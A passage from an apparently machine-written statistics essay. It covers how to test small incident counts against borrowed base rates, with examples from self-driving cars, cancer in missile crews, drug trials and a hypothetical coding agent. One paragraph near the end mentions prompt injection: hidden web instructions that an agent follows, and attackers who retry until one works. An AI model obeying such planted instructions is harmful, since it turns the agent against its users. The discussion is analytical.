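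Stopping a fleet after its first death doesn't change the p-value, because the probability that the first death comes within 3 million miles is 3.4% at the human rate whether or not the fleet stops afterwards. Only the interval's upper limit changes, from 5.57 expected incidents to 3.69 for a record that ends at its first incident. For Uber, this lowers the highest plausible rate from one death in 540,000 miles to one in 810,000. Neither calculation corrects for the selection problem when a company is chosen because it had a death.

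If the cars had carried on, they would have needed a total of 435 million miles with no second death to meet RAND's standard, up from 275 million with no deaths. The requirement rises because the one-sided upper limit on the expected number of deaths is 4.74 after exactly one death, compared with 3.0 after none.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes recovery much harder. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to records with failures. For the assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets its engineering goal, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts the assessor's 90% on a car that kills somebody every 10^15 miles. A death is almost impossible for such a car, so it destroys nearly all of that confidence. The assessor probably never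 believed the car was that good, but the stated beliefs allow it.

### Rules made in advance

Most of these problems come from making decisions after seeing the incident, and an analyst can avoid them by making those decisions earlier. The coding company could announce before release that it will count incidents over the first 300,000 runs, whatever happens. With this *fixed exposure window*, an early incident can't end the record. The company should also write down in advance which events count. If it chooses "destroys customer data that no backup can restore", it can't later narrow this to the type of database that the agent happened to destroy.

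A fixed window has an obvious drawback when incidents are severe. Nobody would want the company to ignore three destroyed databases in the first week because the window had months to run. *Sequential tests*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow an analyst to check the record as often as necessary. The analyst names a rival rate in advance, say ten times the borrowed one, and keeps calculating how much better it explains the record:

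likelihood ratio = 10^k × e^(−9λ)

Each incident multiplies the ratio by ten, and each stretch of exposure without an incident reduces it. If the borrowed rate is correct, the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the analyst can raise the alarm when it does.

Uber's single death gives a ratio of 7.3, well short of the 20 needed to trigger the alarm. Even the rival rate that fits best in hindsight, 29 times the human rate, gives only 11. But a second death at any point in the first 15 million miles would have triggered it. The sequential test requires more evidence than the ordinary one because it allows for repeated checking, which may be a serious drawback when incidents are severe. A company can always stop a deployment on weaker evidence than it would need to conclude that the rate has risen.

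A simpler remedy is to use the first incident only to form the hypothesis, then test the hypothesis on later exposure. If the company decides to investigate after the coding agent destroys a database, it can restart the count at zero. Three new incidents over the next 50,000 runs would be enough to reject the old agent's rate, and the choice of agent could not explain that result.

This works only if the system stays the same, which is unlikely after a death. Uber changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a crash, and made Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking available while the car was driving itself. These sensible changes meant that later miles could no longer test the system that had killed Herzberg. Zhao and colleagues point out that a redesign can also make the earlier data on deaths obsolete.

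### Consistent with the base rate, or equal to it

With Waymo's 4 million miles included, the p-value was 7.8%. An analyst might report that the death was "consistent with the human rate", but it was also consistent with a rate 68 times as high, the top of the Garwood interval. A single death in 7 million miles is almost five times as likely at ten times the human rate as at the human rate itself.

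The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the borrowed rate when the true rate is different. The calculation has two steps: find the smallest count that would give a p-value below 5%, then work out how often a worse system would reach it. For a system ten times as dangerous as its reference population, the results are:

| Expected count at the borrowed rate | Incidents needed to reject it | Chance that the system ten times worse has that many |
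|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.035 (Uber) | 1 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.5 (the coding agent) | 3 | 88% |

Even if Uber's cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have had a 70% chance of killing nobody in 3 million miles. By contrast, a coding agent ten times worse than the old one would probably have caused more than one incident in the company's 50,000 runs, so the single incident is some reassurance that the new agent isn't that bad.

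More exposure can briefly make the test weaker, because incidents come in whole numbers. When the expected count passes 0.051, one incident is no longer enough to reject the borrowed rate, and the power to detect a rate ten times higher drops from 40% to 9%. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which would take about 26 million miles for road deaths if the fleet is ten times worse than human drivers, and almost 800 million if it is only twice as bad.

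Milder incidents happen more often, so they provide larger counts much sooner. Fortune (2018) reports that days before the crash, a manager at Uber warned in an email that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". That rate would produce 200 collisions over 3 million miles. Uber's records, which the NTSB examined, contain 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, or about one per 80,000 miles. Either count is large enough to estimate a rate to within about a factor of two. But the two counts differ by a factor of five, perhaps because the email also covered cars under human control or minor damage that the records left out. And in 33 of the 37 recorded cases, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, so even a precise rate for these incidents might have given little warning that the software couldn't recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

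## When the borrowed rate is itself uncertain

The tests so far treated the borrowed rate as exact. This is nearly true for American road deaths, because the rate comes from tens of thousands of deaths a year. But a company's old coding agent may have caused only a handful of incidents, so a rate estimated from them could easily be several times too high or too low.

### A reference count that is also small

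Suppose the new agent destroys two customers' data in its first 10,000 runs. At the old agent's rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected count is 0.1 and the chance of two or more incidents is 0.5%. But the old rate comes from a single incident in 100,000 runs, so by Garwood's method the old agent's true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. At the top of that range, the chance of two or more incidents would be 11%.

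Przyborowski and Wilenski's *conditional test*, published in 1940, allows for the uncertainty in both counts. It treats the total number of incidents as fixed and uses only how they divide between the two systems. Here the two agents had three incidents in 110,000 runs combined. If the agents are equally dangerous, each incident is equally likely to happen in any of those runs, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the new agent's.

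To derive this, let the reference population have k₀ incidents in E₀ units of exposure, and let n = k + k₀. If both systems have the same rate r, the probability of this particular split, given the total, is:

[e^(−rE) (rE)^k / k!] × [e^(−rE₀) (rE₀)^k₀ / k₀!] ÷ [e^(−r(E+E₀)) (r(E+E₀))^n / n!]

The exponentials cancel, and so does r^n. What remains is a binomial distribution:

P(k | n) = n! / (k! k₀!) × p^k × (1 − p)^k₀, where p = E / (E + E₀)

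The unknown rate no longer appears in the calculation, so the test works the same way whatever the base rate, as *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out. For the coding agent, the probability that at least two of the three incidents came from the new agent is 3 × (1/11)² × (10/11) + (1/11)³, or 2.3%. That is still below 5%, but it is five times the p-value the company got by treating the old rate as exact. If the old rate had come from ten incidents in a million runs, the p-value would be 0.6%, close to the original figure.

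The conditional test also works when the reference population has no incidents. If the old agent had no incidents in 100,000 runs, the test would give a p-value of 1/11, or 9%, for a single incident with the new agent. If we instead took the borrowed rate to be exactly zero, that one incident would seem to prove that the new agent was worse.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, found that the conditional test is too cautious, with fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows. Their *E-test* estimates the common rate from both records together, then adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ at least as much as the observed pair. Its false-alarm rate occasionally exceeds the nominal level, but only slightly. In one of their examples, which dates from 1940, a seller of clover seed finds no weed seeds in a sample,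 and the buyer then finds three in a sample of the same size. The two-sided p-value is 25% by the conditional test and 9% by the E-test. For the coding agent, the E-test gives about 1%.

*Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) relates the conditional test to the probability that one rate is higher than the other. With one pair of priors, the 2.3% is also the probability that the new agent is no more dangerous than the old one. With flat priors for both rates, that probability is 0.3%, so the priors matter a lot when the counts are this small.

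### Rates that differ between populations

A longer reference record makes the borrowed rate more precise, but it doesn't help if the two populations have different rates. Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, measured how large such differences can be. Regulators wanted to compare the number of blood clots, strokes and other events after covid-19 vaccination with the number that would have happened anyway. Li and colleagues estimated the background rates of 15 such events from the records of 127 million people, using the same definitions across 13 databases in eight countries.

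Among women aged 65 to 74, the rate of deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) ranged from 387 per 100,000 person-years in a British database to 1,443 in records from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The 95% interval around each rate was within 5% of the estimate, yet the Medicaid rate was 3.7 times the British one. Li and colleagues found no consistent pattern to explain why rates were higher in some databases.

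Suppose a vaccine programme follows 2,000 women of this age for a year and records 15 clots. At the British rate, we would expect 7.7 clots, and the chance of 15 or more is 1.3%, so the vaccine looks dangerous. At the Medicaid rate, we would expect 28.9, and the chance of 15 or fewer is 0.4%, so the vaccine seems to prevent clots.

Li and colleagues recommend taking both rates from the same database where possible. In a follow-up, Ostropolets, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation* that the choice of database could change a rate by a factor of up to 100. They recommend that analysts who have to borrow from elsewhere use many databases and calculate a *prediction interval*, a range for the rate in the next population. A prediction interval stays wide if the populations differ, whereas the width of a confidence interval for the average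 rate shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate.

An analyst can build this variation into the test by letting the true expected count differ from one deployment to the next. Suppose it follows a gamma distribution with average λ and shape *a*. A large *a* means that all deployments have nearly the same rate, and a small *a* means that they differ widely. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over the gamma distribution, g(x), gives the *negative binomial* distribution:

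P(k) = ∫ [e^(−x) x^k / k!] g(x) dx = Γ(a + k) / (k! Γ(a)) × (a / (a + λ))^a × (λ / (a + λ))^k

Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers. For zero incidents, every factor except the middle one equals 1, so the probability is (a / (a + λ))^a. With λ = 3, the Poisson distribution gives a probability of about 5% for zero incidents, which is the figure behind the rule of three. If the true rates vary with shape a = 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

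| Shape of the gamma distribution | Middle 95% of true rates, relative to the average | Chance of zero incidents when λ = 3 | Expected count at which zero has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation (Poisson) | 1 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.7 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.27 to 2.2 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 3.7 | 25% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 to 5.0 | 38% | 200 |

With shape 1, a coding agent would need 1.9 million clean runs, instead of 300,000, before its record was surprising for an agent from a population with an average rate of 1 in 100,000. The same variation also makes high counts less surprising. When λ = 3, seven incidents are enough for a p-value below 5% under the Poisson distribution, but eleven are needed with shape 1.

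The clot rates that Li and colleagues found are about as spread out as a shape somewhere between 4 and 10 would predict. Other populations vary much more. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, analysed 27,079 cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway at one of 565 American airports. The national rate is 29.4 per million take-offs and landings, with an interval of only about 1% either way. But an airport one standard deviation above the mean has 2.84 times the national rate. If the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, that is as much variation as a gamma distribution with shape 0.5. Knowing the national rate precisely therefore tells an analyst little about what to expect at a particular airport. (Incidents that happen in clusters also make counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, even where the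 average rate is the same everywhere.)

The Poisson and gamma–Poisson calculations test different hypotheses. The Poisson figure of 5% is the chance of a clean record for an agent with exactly the average rate. The gamma–Poisson figure of 25% is the chance for an agent picked at random from a population whose rates vary, where many of the agents with clean records would really be safer than average. The Poisson calculation is the right one if the company only wants to know whether its agent is safer than average. If it wants to know whether the new model caused the difference, it has to allow for the ordinary variation between deployments, as the gamma–Poisson calculation does.

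### How wrong the transfer factor would have to be

Analysts often have no data on how much rates vary, and nothing better than a guess for the transfer factor, f. They can still calculate how far f would have to be from 1 to reverse the result. For each observed count there is a largest expected count at which the one-sided p-value is still 5% or less. Dividing it by r × E gives the value of f at which the verdict changes:

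| Observed incidents | Largest λ at which the count is surprising | Transfer factor that reverses the verdict when r × E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 14 |

For the new coding agent, which had two incidents in 10,000 runs, r × E is 0.1. Its record is surprising at f = 1 and stays surprising unless its customers and tasks make incidents at least 3.6 times as likely as they were for the old agent. With four incidents, they would have to make incidents 14 times as likely for the record not to be surprising. With one incident, the record would be surprising only if f were below 0.51.

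The result for Uber's single death in Tempe is much more sensitive to errors in the borrowed rate. The expected count was 0.035, so the critical factor is 0.051/0.035, or about 1.5. If the roads where Uber tested were 1.5 times as deadly per mile as the average American road, the test would no longer reject the human rate at the 5% level.

For a clean record, the critical expected count is 3, and the conclusion changes only if f is low enough. The old rate predicts six incidents in 600,000 runs, so an agent with no incidents in that many runs has a surprisingly good record. If f is below 0.5, the expected count falls below 3 and the record is no longer surprising.

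Uncertainty about f adds to the uncertainty from a small reference count. In the conditional test, f multiplies the new agent's exposure, giving p = fE / (fE + E₀). If the new agent has two incidents and the reference data have one, the p-value reaches 5% when f is 1.6, compared with 3.6 when the company treated the old rate as exact. Clot rates among women of the same age differed between databases by more than a factor of 1.6, so the company could hardly rule out an f that large without evidence about its customers and their tasks.

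### Giving borrowed data less weight

An analyst can combine the two systems' records and give the borrowed one less weight, instead of testing the new system against the old rate. Medical statisticians have developed most of the methods for doing this, for use in trials that draw on patients from earlier trials. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, says that US Food and Drug Administration guidance allows such borrowing and mentions giving older data less weight. The tutorial warns that indiscriminate borrowing can bias the results and raise the number of false alarms when old and new data conflict.

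The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For Poisson counts, the likelihood of k₀ incidents in E₀ runs is proportional to r^k₀ × e^(−rE₀), so the discounted version is:

r^(a₀k₀) × e^(−r a₀E₀)

This is the likelihood of a₀k₀ incidents in a₀E₀ runs. With a₀ = 0.1, a record of ten incidents in a million runs therefore counts as one incident in 100,000 runs. The full and discounted records give the strong and weak priors used for the coding agent in the discussion of clean records, so the weak prior is the strong one discounted by 90%.

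The choice of a₀ greatly affects the estimate when the new record is short. After two incidents in 10,000 runs, the new agent's estimated rate is 1 in 84,000 with a₀ = 1, 1 in 37,000 with a₀ = 0.1, 1 in 9,500 with a₀ = 0.01, and 1 in 5,000 if the company ignores the old agent.

The *normalised power prior* gives a₀ a prior of its own and estimates it from how well the two records agree, but the data provide little information about it. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) proves that the method discounts old data even when the two data sets agree perfectly. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves, for a broad class of models, that any real discrepancy, however small, drives a₀ to zero as the data accumulate. With small counts, a₀ hardly moves. Even when two incidents occur where the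 old rate predicts 0.1, that outcome is only 2.6 times as probable with a₀ = 0.01 as with a₀ = 1.

A *robust mixture prior* combines an informative prior with a vague one and updates their weights using the new data. Suppose the company gives 80% weight to the old agent's full record of ten incidents in a million runs, and 20% to a vague prior equivalent to a tenth of an incident in 10,000 runs. If the new agent then completes 10,000 runs without an incident, the old record still has 80% of the weight. If those runs include two incidents, it has 60%. With four, it has only about 1%, so the company relies almost entirely on the new agent's own record.

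Chen and colleagues describe a version for analysts with several earlier studies. The informative part of its prior comes from a model in which each study has its own rate, so the width of the prior reflects how much the rates differ between studies. This prior is the Bayesian counterpart of a prediction interval.

### Credibility weighting

Insurers have to set prices for drivers, towns and companies with short claims histories. Their standard solution, *credibility weighting*, averages a customer's own rate with the rate of the whole portfolio:

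estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × portfolio rate, where Z = E / (E + K)

K is the random variation within each customer's record divided by the variation between customers' true rates. If those rates are similar, K is large and the portfolio rate gets most of the weight. For Poisson counts with a gamma prior, K is the prior's *b*, so the gamma updates for the coding agent were already a form of credibility weighting. With the weak prior (*b* = 100,000) and 50,000 runs, Z is one third.

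Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars between June 2025 and April 2026. Rates are per million miles:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 39% | 6.1 |
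| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 46% | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 32% | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12% | 6.1 |

The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of its blended rate. This seems too much for Austin. If its 74 crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for its rate starts at about 8 per million miles, well above the blended rate of 6.1. Austin's weight is low because Jang estimated random variation from how much each city's rate changed between software versions and quarters, and the rates changed far more than a Poisson distribution would predict. Some of this change may come from the mileage estimates, which Jang interpolated from Waymo's published totals. If Jang had assumed Poisson variation, Austin's own rate would have had a weight of about 91%.

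Jang also predicted each city's crashes from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than one that gave them all the same rate. A more elaborate model, which borrowed most from cities with similar streets, did no better than a simple one. In Jang's simulations, it would take about twelve cities to show that the elaborate model outperformed one using a cruder measure of similarity.

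The paper also forecasts crash rates for cities where Waymo has no usable record. Its central estimates are 0.7 per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in the table. This is probably because the forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes. Including it gives roughly 4, 6 and 7, in line with the cities where Waymo already drives, so an insurer who used the published figures would expect far too few crashes.

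### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Developers usually replace a system because they believe the new one is better, and this belief is evidence too. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much it should count. An assessor might be 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst prior that fits these beliefs gives the new system an 11% chance of failing on the next demand, because it puts all the remaining probability on the new system always failing.

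Testing quickly rules that out. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case estimate drops to just over 1 in 1,000. But it can never go below 1 in 1,000, however long the clean record, because the assessor's beliefs allow for a system that fails exactly that often.

The paper's most surprising result is that even an assessor who is *certain* that the new system is no worse than the old one would be too optimistic if they used their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. In one example, the old system's average failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the old system's prior gives an estimate of 1 in 112,000 for the new system, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 1 in 38,000.

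A very unreliable system would almost certainly fail such a long test, so a clean record nearly rules one out. If the developers' improvements turned very unreliable systems into moderately unreliable ones, more of them would pass, so passing would be less reassuring.

### Choosing the discount

The main objection to these methods is that the discount is itself a judgement. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual ways to set it, by expert opinion or by measuring how much the old and new data conflict. Conflict is hard to measure with only a few incidents, so in practice the experts decide. By choosing a₀, a developer with two incidents in 10,000 runs can report any rate between 1 in 84,000 and 1 in 5,000. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) offers a formula for the best discount. The formula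 gives full weight to old data that are fully compatible with the new, but an analyst with two incidents doesn't know how compatible the old and new data are.

Defenders can reply that everyone has to make this judgement, since borrowing a rate unchanged means choosing a₀ = 1 and ignoring it means choosing a₀ = 0. The safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to a₀ = 0, because under it past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call this too strict and argue that the old evidence is still relevant, "but a little less so", after a small change.

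Evidence can also inform the discount. Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a bug fix on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. Where several populations have records, the variation in their rates limits how much any one record should count, and *ANPP* (2024) cites work that derives a₀ from this variation. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 4, even an unlimited reference record counts for no more than four incidents. A record with 1,000 incidents would then need an a₀ of 0.004 or less. The company can also fix a₀ before it sees the new agent's record and publish the results for other values of a₀ as well.

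I find the reply convincing, but a discount can't correct a biased rate. Ten incidents in a million runs and one in 100,000 are the same rate, so a smaller a₀ reduces the borrowed rate's influence without changing the rate itself. If the new agent's customers give it jobs five times as risky, the company needs to multiply the old rate by five before deciding how much weight to give it.

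## What must match before a rate can be borrowed

To correct a borrowed rate, an analyst needs to know what makes it high or low. Any overall rate is an average of the rates in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

r = Σ w_s r_s

Here r_s is the rate in condition s, and w_s is that condition's share of the reference population's exposure. Suppose 80% of the old coding agent's runs edited code and had one incident per 400,000 runs, while the other 20% moved data between databases and had one per 25,000. The overall rate is then 0.8/400,000 + 0.2/25,000, or 1 in 100,000.

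Now suppose half of the new agent's 50,000 runs move data. At the old agent's rate for each kind of job, the 50,000 runs should cause 1.06 incidents, about twice the 0.5 that the overall rate predicts. If the new agent destroys three customers' data, the p-value is 1.4% with the overall rate and 9% with the rates by kind of job.

Unless differences happen to cancel out, the overall rate carries over unchanged only if the mix of conditions and the rates within them are both the same. If only the mix differs, the analyst can recalculate the expected count from the target deployment's exposure in each condition, E_s:

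λ = Σ r_s E_s

*Indirect standardisation*, a method from epidemiology, applies the reference population's rates to the target deployment's mix of jobs. *Direct* standardisation applies the target's own rates to the reference population's mix, but a system with one or two incidents has no usable rates of its own. Without standardisation, a safer system can look more dangerous. If the new agent caused 20% fewer incidents than the old one at each kind of job, its overall rate would still be 70% higher because it does more of the riskier jobs.

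The transfer factor splits into two parts, where a prime marks the target deployment's own figures:

f = (Σ w′_s r_s / Σ w_s r_s) × (Σ w′_s r′_s / Σ w′_s r_s)

The first part corrects for the mix and equals 2.1 for the coding agent. The second part compares the rates within conditions, and standardisation sets it to 1. Any departure from 1 could come from the new agent itself, as the company would like to conclude, or from different customers, safeguards or record-keeping.

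### Lymphoma in missile crews

The lymphoma study of missile officers at Malmstrom used indirect standardisation. Sanderson and Smith multiplied the national lymphoma rate for each five-year age group by the number of person-years the officers had spent in that group. They had records only of officers with lymphoma, so they simulated the rest. They assumed that about 75 officers arrived each year, at an average age of just under 25, and followed each one to 2022.

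Age makes a large difference to the expected number of cases. If 75 officers arrived each year from 1997, they would have accumulated roughly 24,000 person-years by 2022. The national rate is 22.5 cases per 100,000 men a year and 15.5 per 100,000 women, or about 19 overall, which gives 4.6 expected cases. But half of all American patients are over 68 at diagnosis, and few of these officers were much over 50. Age-specific rates give only 1.7 expected cases. The p-value for the eight cases in the registry is about 10% with the overall rate and 0.04% with the age-specific rates.

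The exposure is much less certain than the rates. When Sanderson and Smith varied the number of arrivals from 50 to 100 a year, the expected number of cases for 1962 to 2022 rose from 20 to 40. At the top of that range, the excess since 2000 was still significant (p = 0.2%), but the excess since 1990 no longer passed their corrected threshold. They also assumed that nobody died before 2022, so an officer who arrived at 25 in 1962 still contributed person-years at 85, when lymphoma is common. This may partly explain why they expected 30 cases over the whole period and found 18.

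Even if the ages and headcounts were exact, the national rates would be a poor match because the Air Force selects healthy people. *Early mortality experience in a large military cohort* reports 80.7 deaths per 100,000 person-years among US military personnel between 2001 and 2006, when the civilian rate was above 90 at every age from 19 up. It suggests health screening, fitness standards and universal access to medical care as reasons for the difference. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy worker effect*, and it can hide a real hazard. If missile officers would normally get a fifth fewer lymphomas than civilians of the same age, the expected count since 1980 would fall from 10.2 to 8.1, and the p-value for the 15 observed cases from 9% to 2%.

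The real correction for lymphoma may be smaller. *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, a study of Danish electricians, cites earlier reports that the effect is weak for cancers. One remedy is to compare exposed workers with unexposed colleagues, as *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* did. This comparison can also mislead, because the workers most sensitive to a hazard may leave early, leaving the hardiest to accumulate the most exposure. The coding company would have a similar problem if it offered its new agent first to its most careful customers.

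### Seven assumptions

Standardising by age adjusted for one difference between missile officers and civilians, but an analyst who borrows a rate for an AI system has to consider at least seven differences.

Both counts must use the same *definition of the event*. Abraham and colleagues removed every Tesla incident from a list of self-driving incidents because a human was supposed to be supervising the car. A rate that includes Teslas can't be compared with a count that leaves them out. The coding company would make the same kind of mistake if it compared a log of the old agent's permanent losses with a log for the new agent that also included data customers had restored from backups.

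*Ascertainment* has to match too. When Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports, the two sources put only 15.3% of 85 months in the same phase, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The agreement score of 0.062, known as Cohen's kappa, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

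Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database contained no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence". The state's reports could not put any month in that phase, because companies reported collisions every month. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. The raw counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for late reporting. The state received up to 22 collision reports in a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents. An analyst who tested a count from the news against a rate from the state's reports would find almost any fleet surprisingly safe.

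The Air Force's own cancer study had a similar problem. In its first phase, officials expected 81 cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the missile community and found 23, according to Air Force Times' *Nearly 200 cancer cases surface among missileers in Air Force study*. Recruits' good health can't plausibly explain a shortfall of 72%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Cancer Study Finds Increased Rate of Two Cancers Based on More Data* explains that the first phase covered only people diagnosed through the military's health system or insurance. It would therefore have missed many veterans. Even deaths can go unrecorded, and electronic health records may capture anywhere from 30% to 90% of them, according to Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021) in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*.

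The rate and the new record also need the same *unit of exposure*. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no count of videos made or watched, so they counted the GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, and halved the weight of each bookmark every two years. This may track how widely available the tools are, but a rate per bookmark can't be applied to a company that knows only how many videos its users make.

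The *mix of conditions* must match, or the analyst must correct for the differences, as comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers increasingly do for types of road. Company tests of a coding agent often fail this condition, for example if testers use smaller, tidier databases than customers do. When there are many characteristics to match, some combinations will contain only a few runs. Harton and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting individuals. Using their method, the coding company would estimate the probability that a run with given characteristics came from the new agent, then weight each of the old agent's runs by the corresponding odds. A run with an 80% probability would count four times as much as one with a 50% probability, so the weighted old record would resemble the new agent's work.

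The causes of harm also have to be the same. Suppose the old agent destroyed data only by running the wrong command, but the new agent also reads web pages, where attackers can hide instructions for it to follow (*prompt injection*). The old agent never read web pages, so the reference population contains no runs from which to estimate the rate of this harm, and reweighting those runs can't supply one. An analyst who leaves this harm out has in effect set its rate to zero. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, warn of the same problem in drug trials, where there may be no statistical method that can remove the bias if the patients in two studies hardly overlap.

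Differences in cause matter less when the borrowed rate is only a benchmark. The company can ask whether the new agent destroys more data than the old one did, whatever the reasons, just as a regulator can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers even though only the humans drive drunk. But the company can't use the old agent's record to predict how often attackers will succeed against the new one.

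The two systems need the same *safeguards*, which include everything built around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical advice systems that a test of the model alone can't distinguish, because they use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything.

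A safeguard also may not have the same effect on every model. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models in four set-ups, and two people scored 180 transcripts without knowing which set-up had produced them. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score for helping users do this to the maximum, but had no measurable effect on another's. The scores measured how well the models helped users check answers, not harm, but a company that finds a safeguard halves one model's incidents should be wary of assuming it will halve another's.

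Finally, borrowing a rate assumes *no new reaction from users or attackers*. After months without an incident, customers may approve an agent's commands without reading them, much as Uber's operator in Tempe wasn't watching the road. Attackers adapt more deliberately. If a hidden instruction works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who automates 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the version that worked. Reactions can also lower the rate, for instance if customers make better backups after hearing about a destroyed database.

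### Pocock's criteria

Medical researchers face the same questions when they compare a new treatment with *historical controls*, patients who received the standard treatment in an earlier trial. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six criteria for using them, which Harton and colleagues reproduce. Each has a rough equivalent for the coding agent:

| Pocock's criterion | Equivalent for the coding agent |
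|---|---|
| The earlier patients received the same, precisely defined treatment | The record comes from one version of the old agent, with known tools and permissions |
| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | The runs are recent, and the new agent would have accepted the same jobs |
| Both studies evaluated the treatment in the same way | Reviewers used the same definition of an incident and searched the logs equally hard |
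| Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution | The mix of jobs, databases and customers is similar |
| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | The same company and largely the same reviewers kept both records |
| Nothing else suggests that the results should differ | Attackers and customers behave as they did before |

Pocock wanted to combine the historical patients with a smaller group randomly assigned to the standard treatment in the new trial. The coding company could copy this design by sending a random tenth of its new jobs to the old agent. Random assignment would give both agents similar customers, jobs and attackers, including in ways nobody thought to record. The old agent would probably cause no disasters in 5,000 runs, but it would make plenty of minor errors. If those errors were twice as common as in its earlier record,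 the company would have some evidence that the new jobs are about twice as risky.

Harton and colleagues find that controls taken from ordinary health records can't meet all of these strict criteria. Even closely matched groups can have different rates. The website Testing Treatments (2015) describes 19 comparisons between groups of patients with advanced lung cancer who had no detectable differences and received exactly the same treatment at different times. The death rate in one group ranged from 24% lower to 46% higher than in the other. A 46% difference would almost reverse the result for Uber's single death, where the critical transfer factor was about 1.5, but it would have little effect on the result for the coding agent with two incidents in 10,000 runs, where the critical factor was 3.6.

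*Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* objects that historical controls almost require researchers to know everything that determines how patients respond, which they hardly ever do. Regulators still accept them when the alternative is worse. Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, found that 45 American drug approvals between 2000 and 2019, many for rare diseases, relied on controls from outside the trial.

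In one study, 90% of babies who received a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy survived without permanent ventilation, compared with 25% of untreated babies. No plausible mismatch between the groups would explain such a large difference. A drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants was harder to judge. Reviewers cut the control group from 6,867 patients to 123 and then to 32, making the last cut after an interim analysis had raised concerns about bias. Survival was 38% to 45% with the drug and 25% in the final control group. The regulator approved the drug partly because other sources also showed lower survival without it.

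Historical data rarely meet Pocock's yes-or-no criteria exactly, so Hatswell and colleagues replace them with questions about how the studies differ. They look for *conditional exchangeability*, which means that once the analyst has accounted for patients' characteristics, the old and new studies can be treated as random draws from the same population of studies. The analyst must still decide which characteristics to account for.

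### Transportability

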